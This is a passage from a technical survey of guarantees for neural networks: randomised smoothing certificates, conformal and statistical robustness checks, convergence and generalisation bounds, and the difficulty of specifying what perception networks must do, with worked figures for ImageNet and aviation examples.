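The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, because a normal variable has a 97.7 per cent chance of falling below the point two standard deviations above its mean. Since pB cannot exceed 1 − pA, the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) is always safe to use.

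### Why the radius holds

Suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers A below 3 and B above 3. The input is 1 and σ is 1. The noise pushes the input past 3 only when it exceeds two standard deviations, so pA is 0.977 and R is 2, which is the distance from the input to the boundary. If the input moves by 2, to 3, half the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied.

A real network's decision boundary has an unknown and probably complicated shape. But the noisy copies of an image overlap heavily with those of a slightly altered version, so f's outputs on one set limit its outputs on the other. The proof uses the worst-case classifier, the one with the same pA on the original image that loses the most votes after the change.

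A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies this classifier. It gives the wrong label to the noisy images whose probability the change multiplies by the largest factor. With normal noise, these are the images farthest along the direction of the change, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, as in the example with one input. After a change of size r, it still gives the original label with probability

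Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

This probability is above one half whenever r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), and every other classifier does at least as well. The proof makes no assumptions about f, so f can have any number of layers of any kind. No one can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because f might be the worst classifier.

After smoothing, applying Φ⁻¹ to each label's probability gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit change in the image. Smoothing therefore gives any network a known Lipschitz constant, as in Lipschitz networks, but without restricting its weights.

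### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. They run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. They run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. They calculate a lower limit on pA that is correct with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, they report the label and its radius. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

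Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. The chance of this is pA¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is below 0.1 per cent unless pA is at least 0.99993. At that limit, the radius R is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by about 1.25 of the 255 grey levels.

This procedure cannot give any image a larger radius with the same σ. Running the network on a million copies would raise the radius to only about 4.35σ, even if it classified them all the same way. More noise would increase the radius further but also make the image harder to recognise.

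### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on noisy photographs, because a classifier trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy copies. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided this special training. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

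The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the best result that Carlini and colleagues list from earlier methods in the third column.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues | Standard accuracy, Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
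| 3 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The diffusion model helped most at small radii, where the cleaned copies stay close to the original photograph. *DiffSmooth* (2023) used several low-compute predictions for each cleaned image and reported higher certified robustness than the methods it was compared with.

The diffusion model and classifier together have 857 million parameters, six times as many as VGG16. At a radius of 1, their certified accuracy is more than twice that of LipNeXt, the Lipschitz network with 2 billion parameters, which reaches 22.4 per cent. But Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 runs per certificate, while LipNeXt needs one.

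### The barrier for other norms

Smoothing works much less well when every pixel can change by up to a fixed amount. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for any Lp norm with p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to

1/d^(1/2 − 1/p),

where d is the number of input values. For the L∞ norm this is 1/√d.

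The proof uses a classifier that adds up all d input values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value partly cancels, so it typically changes the total by about σ√d. Raising every value by ε adds εd, so an ε of about σ/√d changes the total by as much as the noise does. The result holds for any noise drawn independently for each input value from the same continuous, symmetric distribution, and normal noise is already close to the best choice.

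The effect is severe for ImageNet photographs, where a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 size of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, certifying that radius would require σ = 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, σ = 0.46 would be enough.

Higher resolution does not necessarily make this worse because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images tolerate more noise. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 16 times as many pixels as one of 56 by 56, and averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter of its original level. A classifier could therefore tolerate four times as much noise on the larger image, which cancels the factor of √16 in the barrier.

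Another response is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) both apply smoothing in lower-dimensional spaces.

### The cost of each certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics card. A camera running at 30 frames a second would take 3,300 pictures in that time. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 photographs would take more than 1,500 hours.

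Using the smoothed classifier without calculating a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12 per cent of photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent.

Park and colleagues replace the voting with a second network that predicts the vote from the original image. They measure how much this network overestimates the winning share on a separate set of images, then subtract a safety margin from its later predictions. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's, and the savings from skipping the voting offset the extra training after about 100,000 images.

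The guarantee now holds on average over images from the same source as the calibration set, instead of separately for each image. The theorem also covers only the smoothed classifier's answer, so an attacker who alters the image might change the second network's answer even when the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) certify images up to 494 times as fast on small devices, without needing to train the network on noise. They approximate the distribution of the network's scores by treating most of the network as linear near the image. They then sample from this approximation, so their confidence limit accounts for sampling error but not for approximation error.

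### Whether smoothing is a design-time guarantee

The theorem is a design-time guarantee, because a robot's makers know in advance that the formula will hold for every image. But they cannot know the radius for an image until the camera takes it. They can measure certified accuracy on test photographs beforehand, but this is a good guide to later performance only if the later images are similar.

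A certificate calculated while the robot is in use is a run-time check. The robot must also use the smoothed classifier instead of the original network, and accept its abstentions. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker could often force the classifier to abstain with a change just inside the certified radius that splits the votes almost evenly.

### Detection and segmentation

Smoothing can be extended to detectors, which return numbers such as the position of a box's left edge. The system can return the median position over many noisy copies of the image. By the same argument as for labels, if the image changes by an L2 size of r, the new median stays between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the positions in noisy copies of the original image. For r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. The system also has to match boxes between copies, because noise can make objects appear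 or disappear.

Segmentation needs a certificate for every pixel. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes SegCertify, a smoothing method that Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2021. It certifies the pixels where one label has a probability of at least τ, such as 0.75, and abstains on the rest. All certified pixels have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

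With many pixels, some certificates are likely to be wrong. If a network labels 131,072 pixels and each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, about 131 could be wrong. The simplest correction divides the 0.1 per cent among all the pixels. A pixel on which every copy agrees then needs only 2.7 times as many copies to get the same lower limit.

Abstentions are a bigger problem. On Cityscapes street scenes, SegCertify abstained on 7 per cent of pixels at a radius of 0.17 and 39 per cent at 0.82. A later adaptive method reduced these figures to 5 and 28 per cent. ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, proposes Lipschitz-constrained segmentation networks as a more efficient alternative to smoothing.

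### Conformal guarantees for segmentation networks

Conformal inference can handle large segmentation networks with fewer runs, but its guarantee is weaker. Suppose an engineer draws 8,000 altered versions of an image at random, scores each by how far it moves the network's outputs, and takes the second-highest score as a limit. Only one of the 8,000 exceeds that limit. If more than 0.1 per cent of all possible altered versions exceeded it, more than eight of the 8,000 would do so on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be at most about 0.3 per cent. The engineer can therefore say with 99.7 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of altered versions, drawn the same way, stay within the limit.

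This guarantee does not apply when someone chooses the inputs. If the small network with two inputs were run on 1,000 random inputs, its largest output would typically be about 1.996, and the next random input would have at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the largest output seen. But every input with x₁ = 1 gives an output of 2, so anyone who could choose the input could exceed that maximum every time.

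Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues first applied this method to segmentation in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (2025). Their score is the largest change in any output value, relative to that value's usual change, so one limit covers every pixel and label at once. One of their networks has 8.3 million output values.

A separate range for each output can be very loose, so they also trained a small network to imitate the large one and bounded the difference between the two. Their follow-up replaces the small network with a set built from up to 4,000 sampled outputs. It compresses these outputs to fewer dimensions and includes every weighted average of them in the set. Conformal inference then adds a margin for outputs that fall outside the set. The table shows the sizes they reached, all at 99.7 per cent confidence.

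| Network and images | Parameters | Input values | Altered versions covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, eye scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| UNet, chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| BiSeNet, street scenes | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| HRNetV2, street scenes | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

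The last network takes images about as large as a full high-definition camera frame, far larger than any input for which a tool in the verification competition found a proof. Hashemi and colleagues used the simpler method with separate ranges for this network. It left less than 0.08 per cent of pixels uncertified at the radii where SegCertify abstained on 7 to 39 per cent.

But smoothing covers the worst change within the radius, while the conformal method covers most changes drawn from a chosen distribution, here a uniform one. With 6.3 million input values, a random change would typically move a linear score only about 1/2,500 as far as the worst change of the same size. A network could therefore pass the conformal test on every image and still have an adversarial example near each one. Hashemi and colleagues leave protection against the worst distribution to future work.

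The conformal guarantee has the advantage of applying to the original network rather than a smoothed version. It could be useful against random sensor noise if the engineer knows the noise's distribution. Tumlin and colleagues have added this guarantee to their verifier to handle networks too large to analyse exactly.

These guarantees still require hundreds or thousands of runs for each new image. Conformal inference can also calibrate a network once, on a set of labelled images, to keep its average error on new images below a chosen level. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* applies this kind of calibration to several segmentation networks. Such calibration is closer to a design-time guarantee because the engineer does the work in advance. However, the standard guarantee assumes that new images come from the same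 distribution as the calibration images, and a change in the weather can break that assumption.

### A statistical certificate for regulators

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using sampling to approve high-risk AI systems. Levy and Perl argue that laws such as the European Union's AI Act require evidence of safety without specifying an acceptable failure rate. An authority would set a maximum failure probability and define the range of conditions to test. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the network's failure probability stays below the maximum.

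RoMA alters an image at random many times and each time records the highest score given to any wrong label. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescaling them if necessary. It then uses the normal curve to estimate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many images in a category and adds a margin of error.

In an earlier comparison on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact failure probabilities by less than 1 per cent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Because RoMA only needs to run the network, it can also test much larger ones.

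Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system that may fail at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour, but they report no measurements from such a system. They say that Hoeffding's inequality, the formula behind gRoMA's margin of error, would let its developer calculate the required number of samples in advance. To estimate an average to within t with a chance α of error, the formula requires

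n = ln(1/α)/(2t²).

For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years. Testing conventional software for such a low failure rate runs into the same obstacle.

RoMA extrapolates from a normal curve so that it doesn't have to observe rare failures. But a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of 1,000 scores rarely includes any much beyond three. A test that finds the sample consistent with a normal distribution therefore provides little evidence about such extreme values. An error of even 0.1 percentage points in the estimated probability would be a million times the 10⁻⁹ target.

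Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed, which often happens when language models process text with typos. Their certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. They warn that even within that range, random sampling could miss a small group of dangerous inputs and lead a regulator to approve an unsafe system.

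## Guarantees that training converges and that its result generalises

Sampling methods give guarantees about a finished network, while other theorems cover its training. Researchers have proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error if a network is wide enough, but most of these proofs require widths far beyond any real network. Zero training error also does not show that a network is safe. An engineer needs to know how often it will be wrong on new inputs, which is the subject of generalisation bounds.

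### Why very wide networks train reliably

Training starts from random weights. The network's output for each of n training examples should equal a target. Gradient descent reduces the squared errors step by step, but it could in principle get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, dealt with this by following the outputs instead of the weights. They studied networks with one hidden layer of m ReLUs. With a step size of η, one step changes the list of n errors roughly as follows:

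new errors ≈ (I − ηH) × old errors

Here I is the identity matrix and H is an n × n matrix whose entries each measure how much a correction to one example's output also changes another's. If H stayed fixed, training would be linear, and any pattern of errors that is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ would be multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step.

Suppose there are two examples, and H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. With a step size of 0.5, two equal errors (λ = 1.5) fall to a quarter of their size at each step, and two equal and opposite errors (λ = 0.5) fall to three quarters. After ten steps, less than 6 per cent of the original error remains in either case.

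In a real network H changes during training, because it depends on which ReLUs are on. It changes less in a wide network, because each neuron's weights need to move less. The output in this model is a sum over m neurons divided by √m, so moving each neuron's weights by about 1/√m is enough to change the output by about 1. With a million neurons, that is a movement of about 0.001, while the starting weights have a typical size of 1. Few ReLUs therefore switch on or off, and H stays close to its starting value, which researchers call lazy training.

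In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) had proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks. They named H the neural tangent kernel and showed that it stays fixed over any finite training time. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* credits them with proving convergence to the lowest possible error at infinite width. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) disagree and present their own theorem as the one that establishes this convergence.

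For finite networks with one hidden layer, the 2018 theorem by Du and colleagues guarantees that after k steps

(sum of squared errors) ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ × (sum of squared errors at the start),

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H in the limit of infinite width. Optimisation researchers call this a linear rate, although the error falls exponentially. The value of λ₀ is above zero as long as no training input is a multiple of another.

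### The width these theorems require

The required width follows from comparing two distances:

1. The proof can keep H close to its starting value if no neuron's weights move farther than about λ₀/n².
2. Training moves each neuron's weights by at most about n/(λ₀√m).
3. The movement stays within the limit if m is larger than about n⁶/λ₀⁴.

The width also has to grow if the user wants a smaller chance of an unlucky random start.

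Deeper networks need different proofs. Du and colleagues proved convergence for residual networks with smooth activation functions and a width of about n⁴. *A Convergence Theory* did so for deep ReLU networks. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reported that this second proof requires a width of n²⁴ and reduced the requirement to n⁸. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, showed that only one layer has to be wide, with about n³ neurons under a common type of random initialisation.

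The table shows these widths for ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. It leaves out constants and factors such as the depth of the network and the distance between the two closest images.

| Theorem | Networks covered | Width required | Width for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer of ReLUs | n⁶ | 4 × 10³⁶ |
| *A Convergence Theory* | Deep ReLU networks | n²⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴⁶ |
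| Du and colleagues | Deep residual networks, smooth activations | n⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep ReLU networks | n⁸ | 7 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Nguyen | Deep ReLU networks, one wide layer | n³ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The widest fully connected layers in VGG16 have 4,096 neurons. The number of training steps is just as unrealistic. Zou and Gu's theorem allows for at least n² steps, each using the whole training set, which would mean about 1.6 trillion passes through ImageNet, whereas developers typically make about a hundred. They also use small batches of images rather than the whole set, and for that method the theorem requires a width of about n¹⁷ divided by the fourth power of the batch size. With batches of 256 images, this is about 10⁹⁴ neurons per layer.

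These widths are sufficient but not necessary, since ordinary networks reach very low training error without them. Their size therefore reflects the weakness of the proofs. *A Convergence Theory* acknowledges that its polynomials are large and might not apply directly in practice. It attributes most of their size to a worst-case treatment of the bend in the ReLU.

### Later theorems

Nguyen also proved that a last hidden layer of n neurons is enough if training starts from scaled weights. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, from 2020, has a similar result in which the wide layer comes first. For ImageNet, connecting n neurons to 1,000 output scores would take 1.28 billion weights, which is a realistic size. But developers do not use Nguyen's scaled starting weights.

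For networks with one hidden layer, the width can be much smaller still. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes a result by Ji and Telgarsky in which the width grows only with powers of logarithms. Their proof uses a property of two-layer ReLU networks that deep networks lack, and it assumes some structure in the labels.

In lazy training, a network's weights barely move, so it behaves almost like a linear model and learns few new features from its data. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves convergence without requiring lazy training, and its result covers many modern designs, including transformers. However, one layer must have more than n × d neurons, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each input and output. For ImageNet, where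 d = 150,528, that is about 190 billion neurons.

Wang's theorem guarantees that training approaches a point where the error is nearly flat. For almost all settings of the weights, an exactly flat point would have the lowest possible error, but a nearly flat point might have a higher error because the constant that links flatness to low error can become very small during training.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, also let the weights move far from their starting values. They add random noise to training and use it to show that H keeps its useful properties. Their theorem needs a width of about n² for one hidden layer and n³ for deep networks, more than the n^(5/3) and n² required by earlier proofs that keep the weights near their start. The noise also prevents the training error from reaching zero. They proved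 that switching the noise off partway through training can bring the error to zero for one hidden layer, but they have not extended this result to deep networks.

### The edge of stability

Convergence proofs usually assume that the step size is small enough for the curvature of the error. Suppose the error is aw²/2 for a single weight w. Each gradient descent step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηa, so w shrinks only if the curvature a is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200, so a curvature of 210 multiplies w by −1.1 at each step and the error grows.

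A network's sharpness is the largest curvature of its training loss in any direction. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness rises during training until it crosses 2/η, where η is the step size. Training then becomes unstable but does not diverge, and something prevents the sharpness from rising much further. If the step size is cut, the sharpness rises again until it reaches the new limit.

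*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) describes how the error oscillates but falls in the long run. Zhu, Wang and colleagues constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and explained why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. Their rigorous analysis covers only this function. Researchers are still working on a general theory, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

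The newest convergence theorems do not cover this behaviour either. Wang requires a step size below 2 divided by a bound on the curvature, and Tsipory and colleagues analyse training in continuous time, where there are no steps. Their theorems are true, but they do not describe how developers usually train networks.

This gap matters less for safety than it seems, because once training has finished, a developer can measure the training error without a theorem to predict it.

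### Why zero training error is not enough

A network can have zero training error and be useless on new inputs. The convergence theorems show this, because most of them hold for any labels, including random ones. Du and colleagues tested their theory on 1,000 random inputs with random targets, so the data contained no pattern to learn. Gradient descent still reduced the training error, and did so faster in wider networks.

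If someone gave each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images one of its 1,000 labels at random, a wide enough network could still memorise every image's label. It would be wrong on 99.9 per cent of new images labelled the same way. A guarantee about new inputs therefore needs a limit on the gap between the error rate on the training examples and the error rate on new examples from the same source.

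### A generalisation bound for VGG16

Suppose someone chooses a network before seeing any of the n training images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on those images by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This bound does not apply to a trained network, because training selects the network for doing well on those images.

One remedy is to make the bound hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are N of them, the chance that any one exceeds the limit is at most N times as large. Setting this chance to α gives

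t = √((ln N + ln(1/α)) / 2n).

At 32 bits each, VGG16's 138 million weights take 4.4 billion bits, so ln N is about 3.06 billion. With 1.28 million images, t is about 35. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information, and researchers call such bounds vacuous. Reducing t to 0.5 would take about 6 billion images.

The other way to reduce t is to consider fewer networks. With ImageNet's images, t falls below 0.5 only if ln N is below 640,000. A file of about 115 kilobytes would then be enough to specify any of the networks considered, whereas VGG16's weights take up 552 megabytes.

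The bound is vacuous because it has to hold for every possible setting of the weights, including those that memorise random labels. The trained VGG16 labels about seven in ten new ImageNet photographs correctly.

### Compressing the network

A developer does not have to restrict training to small networks from the beginning. It is enough to fix a file format in advance, train a large network, and then compress it. If the compressed file has K bits, a slightly more careful version of the same argument gives

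t = √((K ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2n).

The guarantee covers the compressed network, not the original. Compression usually adds some errors, so the developer has to balance file size against training error.

In 2019 Zhou and colleagues used this approach to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet. They removed many of the weights from a small classifier called MobileNet, stored the rest with less precision, and proved that its error rate was at most 96.5 per cent. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues improved the ImageNet bound to about 94 per cent by limiting training to a small number of random directions. Their bound for CIFAR-10 was about 58 per cent. These results help explain why large networks generalise, but the error limits are too high to serve as safety guarantees.

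### PAC-Bayes bounds

Another method, the PAC-Bayes bound, takes advantage of weights that do not need exact values. It bounds the average error of a random network whose weights vary around their trained values, rather than the error of a single network. The developer chooses a distribution of weights, called the prior, before seeing the data, and training produces a new distribution. The bound replaces ln N with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the prior.

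Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training moves the mean by 0.5 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.1, the divergence is 1.9, or about 2.8 bits instead of 32. A weight that moves by 0.1 and can keep its original standard deviation adds only 0.005. But bringing t below 0.5 for VGG16 would require an average divergence of less than 0.005 per weight, so almost all the weights would have to be nearly irrelevant.

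Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful bound on a small problem in 2017. They trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and searched for the distribution of weights with the best bound. For one network with about 470,000 weights, the bound on the error was 16 per cent and the measured test error was about 3 per cent. The network had more than eight times as many weights as training images, so having many weights does not by itself rule out a useful bound.

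A bound can even leave out the number of weights altogether. Tsipory and colleagues quote one from 2025, by Harel and colleagues, for training with added noise:

gap ≤ √((β × starting loss + ln(n/α)) / 2n)

A larger β means less noise. When β is much smaller than n, the gap is close to zero for a network of any size. But Tsipory and colleagues need β to be at least as large as n, up to a constant, to guarantee a low training error. With β = n and a starting loss of 1, the gap could be as large as 0.71.

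A better proof would not remove this conflict, because any theorem that guarantees both low training error and good generalisation has to assume something about the labels. If such noisy training could always fit random labels, the bound would guarantee accurate predictions of new random labels, which is impossible.

### Bounds for large language models

The best results for very large networks are for language models, which have far more training data. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2, with 70 billion weights, by treating each token in the training text as a data point.

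A rough calculation shows why this helps. At 2 bits per weight, 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits. With a trillion tokens, the compression formula would give a gap of about 0.22. The actual proof needs a different inequality because tokens in a text depend on one another, but it also relies on having more tokens than bits. In 2025 Finzi and colleagues found that the gap can shrink as models grow, if the training text grows with them.

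However, the guarantee covers only how well the model predicts other possible next tokens after passages in its training text. It does not cover passages on new subjects, or whether the model's answers are true or safe.

### The held-out test bound

A much simpler bound works for networks of any size. The developer sets some images aside, trains the network without them, and then counts its errors on them. Because the network does not depend on these images, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly:

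t = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Here n is the number of test images. ImageNet has a separate set of 50,000. At 99 per cent confidence, t is 0.0068, so the true error rate is at most 0.7 percentage points above the measured one. The formula has no term for the number of weights, so it gives the same margin for a network with 100 weights as for one with 100 billion.

This is a design-time guarantee that scales to any network a computer can run, and it is far tighter than the compression bounds. Those bounds allow training on every image, but a developer with more than a million images can easily hold out 50,000 for testing.

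The developer must not use the test images to train networks or to choose between them. If a developer tests 1,000 networks on the same 50,000 images and keeps the best, ln(1,000/α) replaces ln(1/α) in the formula, and the margin rises to 1.1 percentage points. The correction is small when the developer fixes the list of networks in advance, but harder to calculate when each result influences the design of the next network.

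The result is still only an average, so a network with an error rate of 1 per cent could be wrong about every pedestrian in a wheelchair if such pedestrians are rare enough in the test images. Demonstrating a very low failure rate also remains infeasible, because it takes as many tests as it does for ordinary software.

### From an error rate to a safety requirement

In aviation, engineers have begun to connect such bounds to safety targets. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, worked on this with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. Their 2020 paper, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, reviews generalisation bounds as a way to support claims about a network's performance on unseen data. Using the example of a system that guides a landing aircraft by sight, it also examines how to turn the network's error rate into a failure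 rate for the whole system. This calculation involves more than the network's error on one image, because the system can combine many images as the aircraft approaches.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives the example of a system that alerts pilots when a network detects a "No Entry" sign in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. Losing the alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this limit among the parts of the system, accounts for two signs per flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the component that contains the network.

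The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. If one detection is enough and misses are independent between images, the network could miss the sign in 49 per cent of images and still meet the limit. If the system required six detections, to avoid false alarms, the network could miss the sign in about 12 per cent.

But the images are not independent. If a sign is faded or partly hidden, the network is likely to miss it in all 12. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, it must miss no more than 0.02 per cent of signs. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15,000 encounters with different signs without a miss, which is practical when the failure is minor.

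### The assumption about future inputs

A trained network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input. As Pai explains, its failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. This probability has no meaning until someone specifies how often each kind of input occurs.

The generalisation bounds for image classifiers and the held-out test bound, like conformal calibration, assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. The simple formulas also assume that the examples are independent. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a million frames from 100 drives provide much less evidence than a million separate photographs, and in some respects are closer to a sample of 100.

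A change in the inputs, such as different weather, is more serious. Suppose a test shows that a network is wrong on 1 per cent of images taken in clear weather. If a tenth of its later images show snow and it gets all of those wrong, its overall error rate will be 10.9 per cent. Testing it on more clear-weather images would reduce the margin of error around the 1 per cent but would not reveal the failures in snow.

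## Stating what a perception network must do

Even if a verifier could check any property of any network instantly, someone would still have to specify what to check. A driverless car's network must, roughly, report a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can write this requirement as a formula over pixel values. A rule about shapes and colours would fail for a person who is crouching, carrying a large umbrella or half hidden by a van.

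### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness can be specified without defining a pedestrian, because it starts from an image that a person has labelled. The only assumption is that a small enough change to the pixels cannot add or remove a pedestrian.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) notes that verification research has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, most notably this one. VNN-LIB, the standard specification language, developed around it and could not express properties that involve several networks. A new version can, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Engineers can therefore specify more kinds of property, but they still have no definition of a pedestrian to use in those specifications.

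A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is locally robust at every image, for any radius, even though it is wrong whenever a pedestrian is present. Certified accuracy excludes these wrong answers by also requiring the network to be right at the original image.

A network that classifies an image correctly, and provably gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of it, can still be wrong about some of those nearby images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at an L∞ radius of 0.4. They altered test images within that radius, by program and by hand, to try to make people see a different digit. The changes made by hand succeeded for 88 per cent of images, and the network agreed with people on only 12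 per cent of the hand-altered images, about the rate expected from random guessing. The proofs were correct that the network's answers would stay the same, but the answers should have changed where people saw a different digit.

A smaller radius reduces the problem. At a radius of 0.3, changes made by hand altered what people saw in 26 per cent of images. Certified radii for photographs are smaller still. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, whereas the largest radius in the randomised smoothing results was 3.

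But a small radius also excludes harmless changes. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by 5 per cent of the full range also has an L2 size of about 19, and the photograph still shows a goldfinch. No radius includes this change and excludes the pineapple.

Other ways of measuring distance do not solve this in general. Suppose some distance put every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. Someone could then classify every image correctly by storing one example of each label and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

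### Changes that a few numbers describe

A more useful precondition would contain the images that a physical change could produce. Engineers can describe many such changes with a few numbers each. The verifier then treats the calculation that turns those numbers into an image as extra layers at the front of the network.

Brightness, contrast and a simple kind of blur are the easiest:

brighter or higher-contrast image = (1 + c) × image + b

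blurred image = (1 − t) × image + t × (fully blurred image)

Both are linear in b, c and t, so a verifier can represent them exactly. It needs extra ReLUs only to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The blur formula mixes a sharp picture with a blurred one, which only approximates a lens gradually losing focus.

A brightness change of up to 0.1 lies inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, so a proof for the ball also covers it. But a network could withstand every such brightness change and still have adversarial examples elsewhere in the ball.

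Rotation is harder because it moves the contents of the image. Suppose a camera has a focal length of f pixels and turns sideways by an angle ψ. A pixel at horizontal distance a from the centre, on the camera's eye line, now shows what used to be at distance

f × tan(ψ + arctan(a/f)).

With a focal length of 500 pixels, turning the camera by one degree shifts the view at the centre of the image by 8.7 pixels. During that turn, a single pixel may change from black to white and back, so straight lines give only loose bounds on its value as a function of the angle.

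The homography method from Durand and colleagues applies this geometry to all six ways a camera can move. The method assumes a flat object because changing the camera's position can change which objects hide others. Turning the camera on the spot does not, so it needs no assumption about the scene's shape. They applied the method to networks from the verification competition, using 100 images from each data set. The table gives the share of images for which they proved that a correct answer would not change.

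| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
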